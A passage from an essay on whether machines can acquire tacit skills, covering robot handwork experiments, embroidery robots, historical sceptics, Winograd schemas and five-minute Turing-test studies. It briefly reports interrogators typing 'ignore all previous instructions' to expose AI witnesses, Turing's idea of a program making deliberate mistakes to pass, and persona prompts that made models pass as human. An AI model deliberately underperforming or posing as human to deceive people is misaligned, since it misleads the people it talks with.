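|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 | 9 | 9 | 182 seconds |
| Put all the tools except the hammer in a bin | 3 | 2 | 9 | 403 seconds |
| Pour cubes onto a plate | 1 | 5 | 7 | 235 seconds |
| Put a bowl on a plate | 2 | 0 | 7 | 484 seconds |
| Nest cups inside the largest | 1 | 3 | 9 | 262 seconds |
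| Push four cubes into a straight row with a spatula | 0 | 0 | 9 | 601 seconds |

Overall, the general model succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, FLUX 3 Action in 49 and π0.5 in 30. The comparison was slightly unfair, because only the general model could restart the arm after a collision stopped it. Without this ability it succeeded in 94 trials, still nearly twice as many as FLUX 3 Action.

The Apple system's main advantage seems to be that it detects when something has gone wrong and finds another way. When a bowl was too wide to grasp, it slid a plate against the bin the bowl was standing on and pushed the bowl off the edge onto the plate. In a separate demonstration, it could not reach a mustard bottle, so it used a wooden spoon to tip the bottle towards itself. Brooks had complained that robot models go straight from what their sensors detect to the next action, whereas people follow a plan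 and use their senses to adjust it. The Apple system does plan, though mainly from camera images.

The method is also slow. A successful trial took 280 seconds on average, and the arm spent 211 of those seconds waiting for the model to reason. Bagherieh and colleagues admit that this makes it impractical for now. They expect the wait to shrink as models become cheaper, which seems likely, but fast handwork may remain difficult if an object slips before the model can react.

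Nine successes out of nine is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of only 72 per cent would manage that about one time in twenty. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) criticises typical evaluations as narrow, often with fewer than 15 trials, and uses more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks. The choice of tasks also affects the results. π0.5 succeeded in 28 per cent of Apple's trials but only 13 per cent of RoboDojo's.

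### Skill in a folder of notes

Bagherieh and colleagues also let their system practise on RoboDojo's simulated tasks and keep notes and code in a folder. The model's settings did not change. On arrangements it had not practised, it succeeded 26.4 per cent of the time without practice and 84.1 per cent after up to 48 practice attempts per task. RoboDojo's expert operators succeeded less often, at 76 per cent, but they worked through virtual-reality controls, which probably made them clumsier than they would be with their own hands.

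In one task the robot had to take a mahjong tile from a stack and stand it at the end of a row. Nobody told it that the tile had to be the right way up. It compared the final pictures of a failed attempt and a successful one, found that the red symbol was upside down in the failure, and recorded which end of the tile was the top. This lesson and another about when to open the gripper raised its success rate from 10 to 100 per cent.

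Other models could use the notes. Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, reached 19.8 per cent after its own practice but 42.7 per cent with the notes Opus 5.5 had written. So one model could write down part of the skill for another to use, which neither Polanyi's cyclist nor a network that copies demonstrations can do. The notes conveyed only part of the skill, since Haiku still did half as well as Opus with the same notes. The tasks were also simulated.

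These results also bear on Goldberg's estimate. With the same software and sensors, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8 per cent of trials on another set of 120 simulated tasks, while an older model, Opus 4.5, succeeded in 35.2 per cent. Improvements in general-purpose models can evidently replace a lot of robot data, at least for tasks that a slow two-finger gripper can do.

### Embroidery, and hands that last

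Companies often announce more impressive feats than these, with less evidence. On 30 September 2026 the Chinese company Agilink released a video of its OmniHand 3 Ultra doing silk embroidery. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Fu Xianghong, a master of the Suzhou style, taught the hand. It threaded a needle with an eye no wider than 0.15 millimetres, which requires far finer control than the one to three centimetres in Holson's estimate.

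*机器人“拜师”苏绣！最细的活，最硬的考题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, gives more detail. An embroiderer splits a silk thread in two, then splits the halves, and so on until there are sixteen strands, and each split affects the tension of the next. The robot hand did the first two or three splits, and the teacher helped with the rest. The article describes the video as free of computer animation but gives no success rate or number of attempts. One good take shows that the hand can make the movements, but not how often the needle missed or whether the hand could manage with another thread in another room.

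The demonstration does not count against Brooks either, because the OmniHand's developers seem to agree with him that video is not enough. The hand has touch sensors from its fingertips to its palm, and the developers used data from remote control as well as trial and error for some movements.

Some companies that build robot models make broader claims. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a successor to π0.5 can operate kitchen appliances in places it has not seen before and fold laundry with a robot that had not been trained to do so. If independent testers found the same, this would matter more than the embroidery because it involves new surroundings rather than one rehearsed task.

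A robot hand must also be durable enough for the work. The OmniHand has 21 independently moving joints, and Agilink says in a press release carried by Thailand Business News' *Chinese robot hand learns Suzhou embroidery* (2026) that it has shipped more than 15,000 hands of all types. Boston Dynamics chose a simpler design for the new hand of its Atlas humanoid, which has 13 independent movements and no little finger. Its designers wanted something simple and reliable enough to mass-produce, according to Губайловский's *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*, a report in a Russian magazine. Europa Press' *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas* (2026) reports that the company has shown the hand using drills and grinders.

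*How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control* (Lee, 2026) quotes an interview in which Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". Every extra joint needs a motor, or a cable to a motor elsewhere, and all of it has to fit into a small hand that constantly bumps into things. A hand that closely copies the human one therefore tends to be fragile or expensive, often both, and unlike a human hand it can't heal. Rodriguez made the same point about an earlier Atlas hand in Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, saying that unnecessary fingers lower reliability and raise costs.

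For this reason most industrial robots still use suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. The trade-off is good evidence for the data-and-hardware argument today, but engineers can improve motors and materials. RoboDojo's operators also showed that a person can do a lot with simple grippers.

### What would prove the sceptics wrong

The strongest form of the body argument, that only a living body can have such skills, has already failed for simple handwork. The evidence here supports Collins, who thought machines could in principle acquire bodily skills, better than Dreyfus, who had doubted that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough for table tennis. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against human players of varying ability. Whether robots can master fine crafts is still an open question, since nobody has yet published a robot's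 success rate at embroidery.

Brooks's claim is harder to test because it concerns human-like dexterity in general. Holson has proposed suitable tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. If a robot trained only on ordinary video, with no sense of touch, could do most of these tasks in unfamiliar homes, Brooks would be wrong about the method. If robots needed touch sensors to do them, he would be right about touch but might still be wrong about the date. A humanoid with modest dexterity that earned its owner a profit before September 2035 would refute his forecast, whatever sensors it had.

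The best evidence against Goldberg would be a robot that could do many kinds of manual work after learning from only a few years of robot data. Apple's experiment is a step towards this, but its twelve tasks are a small sample of what hands do, and the arm took ten minutes to line up four cubes. A stronger test would use objects the developers had not chosen, hundreds of trials, and a time limit based on how long people take. RoboDojo's charger and pen would be good objects to start with.

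## Can a machine converse without a body or a place in society?

Typing a reply takes no dexterity, so the lack of touch data that holds robots back hardly matters for conversation. But people find it as hard to explain how they choose their words as how they keep their balance, and for almost four centuries sceptics have argued that machines could not answer as people do. Some thought nobody could prepare a machine for everything it might hear, and others thought that using words properly requires a body or membership of a society. Large language models have neither a body nor a place in society, and people now often take them for human in short typed conversations.

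### From Descartes to Collins

Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), gave two ways to tell a machine from a person, however lifelike the machine looked. One is the rare-case argument, and the other is conversation. He granted that a machine might utter fitting words, such as asking what someone wanted when touched in one place and crying out that it was hurt when touched in another. But it could never arrange words to suit whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought this took more than the ability to make the sounds, since parrots can make them and still cannot talk as we do.

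Here too he assumed that a machine needs a separate part for each action. His argument is strong against a machine that stores its replies. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different strings of ten words, and if only one in a trillion makes sense, the machine must still be prepared for 10¹⁸ sentences. But his conclusion that a machine could never converse depends on the assumption that it must work this way.

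In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test that now bears his name, which uses only typed messages. Turing (1950) also answered objections, including the "argument from informality of behaviour", which is an unstated-rules argument for "never". The premise is that nobody can write rules for every situation. For example, a driver who stops at a red light and goes at a green one may have no rule for when both come on together. The conclusion is that people do not live by a complete set of rules, so they cannot be machines.

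Turing agreed that nobody could write such rules, but thought the argument confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are instructions a person can consciously follow. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". People may obey laws of behaviour even if they lack a complete set of rules of conduct. Failing to find such laws doesn't show that there are none. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one.

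Turing did not expect programmers to write out the skill of conversation either. He guessed that a program might need about a billion binary digits, which would take sixty people fifty years to write at his own rate of a thousand a day. He preferred to build a simple program and teach it like a child, though it would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. In an early reply to the argument that conversation requires a body, he cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, as proof that a pupil can learn as long as she and her teacher can communicate.

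In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) used a short example to argue against the hopes of his own field. A boy finds the toy box he was looking for, and the next sentence reads, "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel declared that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

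Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. This is the unstated-rules argument with facts in place of rules. The strength of his claim varies, as it does in Dreyfus's paper. "No imaginable program" rules out success forever, but he concluded only that good automatic translation was out of the question for the "foreseeable future". Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified translators, just after saying that the field might need a radical change of approach.

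Dreyfus thought that even an endless encyclopedia would not be enough for a machine to understand language, because much of what people use to understand a sentence is not a collection of facts. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that knowing what a chair is involves knowing how to sit in one, which depends on having a body that gets tired and bends at the knees, and on living among people who use chairs. He called this a background that people share and rarely notice. This combines the body and society arguments, and together they imply that a computer with neither a body nor a place in society could never converse.

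Harry Collins based his argument on society alone. The website Conversational Leadership quotes two theses from his 2018 book *Artifictional Intelligence*. The first is that no computer will speak a language fluently, pass a "severe" Turing test and match human intelligence unless it is fully embedded in ordinary human society. The second is that incremental progress on current techniques will not embed a computer in this way.

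Collins called a test "severe" if it was long and let highly skilled judges ask about almost anything, according to Baum (2020), in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book. After many years among gravitational-wave physicists, Collins had himself passed a test of this general kind, in which they could not tell his answers from a physicist's. He thought Dreyfus had made too much of the body, because people with severe physical disabilities still become fluent. As evidence that programs lacked a place in society, he had Google Translate turn "I field at short leg", an expression from cricket, into other languages and back. It came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, but from French it came back as "I plant with short leg".

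Not all specialists shared his view. Baum and two colleagues had asked researchers working on general AI whether it would need a physical or virtual robot body, and most thought a text or voice connection would probably be enough.

### How a program can find the playpen

A large language model starts training with no information about pens. It receives the start of a passage and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Most models use pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose John's story continues "He climbed over the" and the next word is "rail". The penalty is 3.9 if the model gave "rail" a probability of 2 per cent, and 1.6 if it gave 20 per cent. The computer then adjusts the model's settings to reduce the penalty, as it did for the digit reader, and repeats this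 over a huge amount of text. Settings that treat John's pen as a writing tool make "rail" unlikely, so training tends to replace them with settings that distinguish the two kinds of pen.

The sizes of things affect what people write, even though few people have ever written that a toy box is bigger than a ballpoint. People mention pens in boxes, pockets and drawers, and lambs, toddlers and toys in pens. Some invented figures show how these patterns could reveal which kind of pen a writer means, without anyone measuring a pen. Suppose 95 in every 100 mentions of "pen" mean the writing tool, so the odds are 19 to 1 against an enclosure. Suppose also that writers say something is "in the pen" in one of every 200 mentions of the tool, where it is usually ink, but in one of every four mentions of an enclosure. The phrase is then 50 times as common with enclosures, so the odds become 50 to 19 in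 favour of an enclosure. If the thing inside is also 20 times as likely to be a box or a toy when the pen is an enclosure, the odds rise to 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98 per cent.

Bar-Hillel had seen that a program that only checks which words are nearby will treat "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" alike, although the pen is a writing tool in one and an enclosure in the other. A language model uses a different method from the sum above, and it does more than count neighbours. It represents each word as a long list of numbers that also reflects the word's position. In each layer, it calculates how relevant the earlier words are to each word and mixes their numbers into that word's own. The thing inside and the thing around it can therefore affect the prediction differently.

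Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had hoped that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for a reader who already knows about the world. He was right, but a trained model's settings also reflect a huge number of other passages, which supply something like the encyclopedia he thought nobody could compile. The model doesn't need a separate entry for each of the infinitely many facts about eight chairs, because the same settings can answer questions that nobody has listed.

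A correct answer about John's toy box would prove little today, since the sentence has been in print with its solution for more than sixty years. A better test would use many sentences of the same kind.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011. It consists of pairs of sentences such as "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too big" and the same sentence ending in "too small". Changing that one word changes what "it" refers to, and people see this immediately because they know how objects fit into containers.

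In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, Collins recommended a version that readers could try on their phones. In French, a trophy is masculine and a suitcase feminine, so a translator must decide which one "it" means. Google Translate chose the trophy both times. Collins called such tests "disenchantment devices", and in the same interview he doubted that a machine would pass a good Turing test by 2029.

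Programs soon passed this test. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to do better than chance got 57.1 per cent of the original examples right in 2018, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A year later, the language model RoBERTa got 90.1 per cent right, about as many as people do. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the successful systems first learned from large amounts of text and then trained on problems of this kind.

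*Generalised Winograd Schema* objects that programs could exploit weaknesses in the test without human-level intelligence. This is probably true, so a score of 90 per cent is weak evidence of general common sense. But the designers chose these sentences because they seemed to require knowledge of the physical and social world, and programs without bodies got most of them right. Answering them therefore doesn't require a body.

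### Five minutes with two strangers

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test in what most scholars regard as its original form. An interrogator messaged a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes. Both tried to seem human, and the interrogator then judged which was the person. The 284 participants were students at the University of California, San Diego, and people who do paid tasks online. They played 1,023 games that counted, typically eight messages long.

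Some models got only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with useful background such as recent news. Others also got a persona, a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and does not pretend to know a lot. The program delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. The table shows how often, in per cent, interrogators judged the machine rather than the person to be human.

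| System | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

If interrogators cannot tell the machine from the person, they should choose the machine about half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona significantly more often than that, so it seemed more human than the people did. The result for ELIZA shows that interrogators were not just guessing. Some of those who chose ELIZA said that an AI would not be so rude.

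Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction, not the standard for passing. It came true about 25 years late. Interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona, and 64 per cent even without it.

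Because the model depended on a persona prompt, someone could say, as Collins did of a car whose rules people keep updating, that the social skill belonged to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen think this makes no real difference, since developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. The model also had to produce every answer itself, since a page of advice on how a 19-year-old types doesn't contain the answer to a stranger's question about her weekend.

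The interrogators were not very demanding, however. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they said something strange or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A witness who did not know something that any AI would know was usually a person. Turing anticipated this when he wrote that an interrogator might expose a machine by its "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic, and that a program playing the game would therefore make mistakes on purpose.

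The experiment refutes Descartes's claim, since the models replied to whatever strangers chose to type. It does not meet Collins's standard of skilled judges and long questioning.

### Harder tests

Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Popular AI (2026) reports in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-5 was among the models that passed in the version of Jones and Bergen's study that a journal published in May 2026.

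The San Diego students judged GPT-4.5 to be the human, over a fellow student, more than two-thirds of the time, even though they could ask about slang or places to eat on campus. If conversation depends on belonging to a society, this local knowledge should have helped them identify the machine. They did spot the machines more often than the online workers, who shared less with one another, and GPT-4.5 had some help from a list of psychology courses in its prompt.

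*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) moved the test to Finland. Developers have much less Finnish than English text to train on, and many Finns use AI, so they may recognise its style. A language model passed there too, in Finnish. This counts against the idea that models can imitate only Americans, the people their training data covers most.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, with 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 37 AI systems (*Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, 2026). Conversation was one of six tasks, which also included describing pictures and estimating colours. They found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing but had not closed.

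The evidence is still weakest for long conversations and expert judges. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) found that a more elaborate test was more revealing than a simple one, and warned that models often struggle to stay consistent in long conversations. That was fair in early 2025, but models have improved a lot since. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes a two-phase test in which the first phase finds the people who are best at spotting machines and only those people judge the second. Jones and Bergen also recommend longer tests and expert judges. If a model that had learned only from text passed a test lasting hours with such judges, it would refute Collins's main thesis. The thesis has not been refuted so far mostly because the published tests are too easy.

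### What Collins says now

Collins has changed his argument to take account of language models. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), he says that they come closer to growing up in a society than any earlier AI did, and that this explains their success. He thinks they are brilliant at writing fluent English because nearly everyone whose text they learn from writes fluently. But they learn from the internet, where truth, error and deliberate deception look much the same. A child first learns in a family whose members call a rattle a rattle every time, and Collins speculates that this is how people acquire the idea of truth. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not exist, one had errors in its title and date, and two were other authors' books with altered titles.

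Such inventions are a serious fault, but they concern honesty more than fluency. Collins's 2018 thesis held that fluency, too, depends on being fully embedded in society. If he meant that claim to stand alone, it has failed by his own account. He argues that critics should say engineers will "never" manage something without a particular step, because everyone learns something if the critics are wrong. His "never" is therefore a challenge to engineers as well as a forecast.

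*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) shifts the emphasis to speech. Collins had once sent gravitational-wave physicists a well-written paper from the fringe of their field and asked why they would ignore it. They mentioned its style, a journal they had never heard of, and the fact that it seemed to belong to an old controversy. Physicists learn to make such judgements by talking to one another, and language models have no access to those conversations. The argument has thus become one about data, and Collins and Thorne themselves say the technology is nearing the point where one could imagine placing a model in such a group to learn from what its members say.

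Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment with the Monty Hall problem. In the standard problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, one with a car in it and two with goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times out of three. Their version is set after an apocalypse, and they asked whether the contestant should swap. In April 2025, all twenty language models they tried recommended swapping. They also got fourteen replies from people and set four aside as unsuitable. The other ten all considered whether a goat might now be worth more than a car. If the contestant wants a goat, she should keep her box, which holds a goat two times out of three.

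They conclude that models only seem to get cleverer, because people discuss new puzzles in writing and the models learn the answers. They therefore predict that models will solve this one within a year or two. The two groups differed strikingly, but on a single question and in a small sample. The researchers had also just explained the ordinary version to the human participants, who may have guessed that the apocalypse was there for a purpose. Even if models do solve the puzzle, that won't show which explanation is right, since they would also improve if they became better at reasoning. A more informative test would be to write new puzzles every few months, keep them unpublished, and see whether newer models do better on them.

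One observation in the paper counts against its conclusion. ChatGPT once failed a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass, so the contestant could see the car, but later got it right. Collins then invented a version in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT "handled this version perfectly", and the paper calls this a puzzle. Having read other people's discussions of glass doors does not obviously explain that success. The robot system that worked out which way up a mahjong tile goes did so by comparing its own failures and successes, not by finding the answer in other people's writing.

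### Borrowed knowledge and understanding

A wider group of critics accept that the models perform well but credit the people who wrote the training text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares the models to print, libraries of images and internet search, which let people use information that others created, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise it. Collins quotes Alan Blackwell, who says more bluntly that the performance of programs that learn from human labels "appears human because it is human".

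This view is largely correct about where the knowledge comes from. But people also get their language and most of what they know from others, as Collins has long argued. The society argument was right that conversation depends on knowledge held by a society. Its mistake was the assumption that nobody could acquire enough of that knowledge to converse without taking part in that society.

Whether the models understand what they write is a separate question, and "understand" can mean two things. One is having some experience of meaning, as a person does when a sentence makes sense. No Turing test can show whether a machine has this experience, because a machine without it could in principle give the same replies. Turing answered this objection in his own paper by saying that we cannot observe one another's experience either, and follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. Collins and Thorne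 call language models "at worst, astonishingly convincing zombies". They accept that the models may have human-like understanding, but decline to pursue the question.

Understanding can also mean having an internal grasp of a subject that produces the right answers in new cases. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, in terms of the internal causes of what a system does. Researchers can look for evidence of this second kind of understanding by examining a model's internal workings or by giving it problems that nobody has written about. The results so far are mixed.

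The claims about performance are much easier to judge. The Turing tests show that a machine without a living body or an upbringing can hold a five-minute conversation that people take for human, so the arguments that conversation requires a body or a place in society fail for conversations of that length. The tests do not show how the same machine would do after several hours with a judge like Collins, who spent decades learning to talk like a physicist.

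## Which kinds of argument failed, and which held up?

Machines can now do at least part of each of the five tasks, so most of the predictions about them can be checked. The table covers the main claims with a clear date and a definite task, and scores each one in three ways. "Never" is wrong once any machine does the task. "Not by existing methods" is right if the methods the person had in mind failed, even if a later one succeeded. For "not soon", the table uses the person's own date if they gave one and otherwise counts anything within ten years as soon. Anyone who said "never" also gets a score for the two weaker claims, because "never" implies them. A dash means that the person did not make the claim.

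| Claim | Argument | Never | Not by existing methods | Not soon | First success (years after the claim) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus, 1965: varied handwriting | Unstated rules | Wrong | Right | Right | Cheque reader, 1996 (31) |
| Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003: scrawled handwriting | Unstated rules | – | Right | – | Old letters and minutes, 2025 (22) |
| Dreyfus, 1965: chess | Judgement | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Deep Blue, 1997 (32) |
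| Dreyfus, 1965: Go | Judgement | Wrong | Right | Right | AlphaGo, 2016 (51) |
| Fotland, 1997: Go by brute force | Judgement | – | Right | – | AlphaGo, by another method, 2016 (19) |
| Hut, 1997: Go in perhaps a hundred years | Judgement | – | – | Wrong | AlphaGo, 2016 (19) |
| Coulom, 2014: Go in perhaps ten years | None given | – | – | Wrong | AlphaGo, 2016 (2) |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004: turning left in traffic | Unstated rules | – | Right | Right | Public driverless taxis, 2020 (16) |
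| Collins, 2010: driving in traffic | Society | – | Unclear | Borderline | Public driverless taxis, 2020 (10) |
| Dreyfus, 1967: table tennis | Body | Wrong | Right | Right | Robot wins 13 of 29 matches, 2024 (57) |
| Brooks, 2025: human-like dexterity | Data and hardware | – | Open | Open | None yet |
| Goldberg, 2025: general-purpose robots | Data and hardware | – | – | Open | None yet |
| Descartes, 1637: answering whatever people say | Rare cases | Wrong | Right | Right | Five-minute Turing test, 2025 (388) |
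| Bar-Hillel, 1960: the box in the pen | Unstated rules | Wrong | Right | Right | Sentences of this kind, 2019 (59) |
| Dreyfus, 1972: conversation | Body and society | Wrong | Right | Right | Five-minute Turing test, 2025 (53) |
| Collins, 2018: long conversation with expert judges | Society | Open | Open | Open | None yet |

All seven of the settled claims that machines would never do something were wrong. Of the claims about existing methods, nine were right and one was wrong. The wrong one was Dreyfus's claim about chess, since Deep Blue won with much the same method as the programs of 1965, on far faster machines. Collins's 2010 claim is hard to score because neural networks already existed then, but nobody had trained them on nearly as many recordings of traffic as were used later.

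These totals are less reliable than they look. Dreyfus made five of the seven wrong claims of "never", and the one about table tennis comes from Papert, who was attacking him. The good record of "not soon" is also easy to match, since someone with no argument who said "not within ten years" about every task would have been right in 11 of the 13 settled rows. Being right about methods is better evidence because it required some knowledge of how the programs worked.

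### What Dreyfus got right

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares Dreyfus with the founders of the field he criticised. In 1955 four scientists proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College finding out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems by the end of the summer. The four knew as much about computers as anyone, and their plan was careful, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the four should have been more reliable by every reasonable standard of the time, but that Dreyfus turned out to be.

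Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, had suspected that Dreyfus's paper was poor. After reading it, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found Dreyfus careless with words, and says that when Dreyfus called something impossible for a digital computer, he often meant a computer programmed with the methods of the day. If so, Dreyfus's three 1965 claims in the table are about existing methods, and two of them are right. This reading seems a little too kind, because Dreyfus also wrote that real progress must await computers of an entirely different sort, which suggests that he objected to the machines as well as the programs.

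Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the four people behind the Dartmouth plan, had seen the same weaknesses as Dreyfus but was more careful, limiting his doubts to existing methods. In 1961 remarks that Muehlhauser quotes, he said that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which no single component has an easily described function. He thought it might be very difficult to invent, but treated it as a research problem. A neural network fits his description well, although engineers run it as a program on ordinary digital computers.

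The verdict on Dreyfus also depends on its date. Armstrong and colleagues include his claim that computers could not deal with the ambiguity of language among the points they call astoundingly prescient for 1965. That claim still looked right in 2014, but five years later a language model matched people on sentences that researchers had chosen for their ambiguity.

### The economists change their minds

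Economists relied heavily on the unstated-rules argument, and some of them have since examined what went wrong. Susskind (2018), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, lists tasks that economists had said could not be automated. Autor and colleagues named driving in 2003, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later. In 2013 Autor and David Dorn named taking orders and waiting at tables. Later that year, two American restaurant chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay. In 2015 Autor named identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that could do this came out before the end of the year.

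The list makes the economists look more wrong than they were. The cars of 2005 crossed a desert, and Susskind concedes in a footnote that their autonomy was low. A tablet avoids the need for most of a waiter's skill by having customers enter their own orders. The bird app is a fairer example.

Susskind's explanation is more useful than his list. Autor had assumed that a programmer must understand the steps of a task before a machine could copy them. When machines began to learn from examples, Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, said that they were inferring "the rules that we tacitly apply". Susskind replies that the machines often find quite different rules. A Stanford program judges from a picture whether a mark on the skin is cancerous, as accurately as dermatologists do. It compares the picture with 129,450 past cases, and there is no reason its rules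 should resemble a doctor's. AlphaGo won its second game against Lee Sedol after playing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move that experts considered awful, according to Susskind.

He is clearly right about Go, since AlphaGo Zero predicted experts' moves less well than a network trained on human games and still beat it. Autor's account fits traffic and conversation better, because their customs are nothing more than people's habits, whereas a game has a winner whatever the players' habits are. A flash of the headlights means whatever local drivers take it to mean, so a car that learned some other rule would cause accidents. On either account, the machine manages without anyone stating the rule, which is enough to defeat the unstated-rules argument.

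Autor's view has changed a great deal. In 2014 he thought that the obstacles to automating tasks that require adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". Autor (2022) wrote that AI overturns the assumption that computers can do only what people explicitly understand, and that he found it harder to say what AI cannot do than what it can. His example was recognising a chair. A rule that requires legs and a back leaves out stools, a looser one lets in tables, and "suitable for sitting on" is as hard to define as "chair". A program can still learn to recognise chairs from labelled photographs.

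Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, called AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge". Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, wrote that it has "arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". They find it ironic that computers now know more than they can tell us, since the machines can seldom explain what they have learned.

### How the other arguments did

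The premise of the unstated-rules argument is still true, since nobody has written down the rules for reading messy handwriting or turning left in a car. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, hand-written rules do fail where people have no conscious theory of what they do, but there is no clear reason to withhold rules from AI where people have them. Driverless cars combine penalties written by engineers with predictions learned by a network.

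The judgement argument failed in chess because calculation made up for poor judgement, and in Go because machines learned something that works like judgement. According to Collins, people had thought a computer could be certain of winning at chess only if it followed every line to the end of the game, and everyone was surprised that it was enough to look a little further ahead and estimate who stood better. Collins concludes that Dreyfus was not as wrong as he appears, because he argued from what people knew at the time. This excuses his forecast more than his argument, which gave no way of telling how much calculation would be enough.

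People who make this argument also tend to overrate human judgement. Autor mentions the common claim that AI cannot make complicated, high-stakes decisions because it lacks context. He answers that this would be convincing if people made such decisions reliably, but that the evidence strongly suggests they don't.

The body argument rests on a confusion between how people acquire a skill and what the skill requires. Dreyfus held that knowing what a chair is involves knowing how to sit in one, yet a program with no body can identify chairs in photographs. One could answer that the program doesn't really know what a chair is, but the argument would then have no implications for performance. The argument still has some force for handwork, though the evidence there about touch sensors and motors supports the data-and-hardware argument just as well.

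The society argument failed for driving in traffic and for short conversations, for much the same reason in both cases. No one has yet tested it in a long conversation with expert judges.

The data-and-hardware argument has held up best, partly because it is the most modest. It specifies what machines lack, and therefore what would change the outcome, and it correctly identifies handwork as the area where they are furthest behind. But it has had little time to fail, since the two forecasts in the table that rest on it date from 2025.

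The rare-case argument looks bad in the table only because Descartes extended it to claim that machines could never converse. The modest form of the argument is that a machine will do a task well but sometimes fail where a person would not, as happened with KataGo's rings, the Cruise taxi and invented lines in old documents. It applies to medicine too. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Knowable Magazine that even an AI that reads certain images more reliably than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that people would not. The argument's weakness is that it gives no rate for such failures.

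### Was social skill the last barrier?

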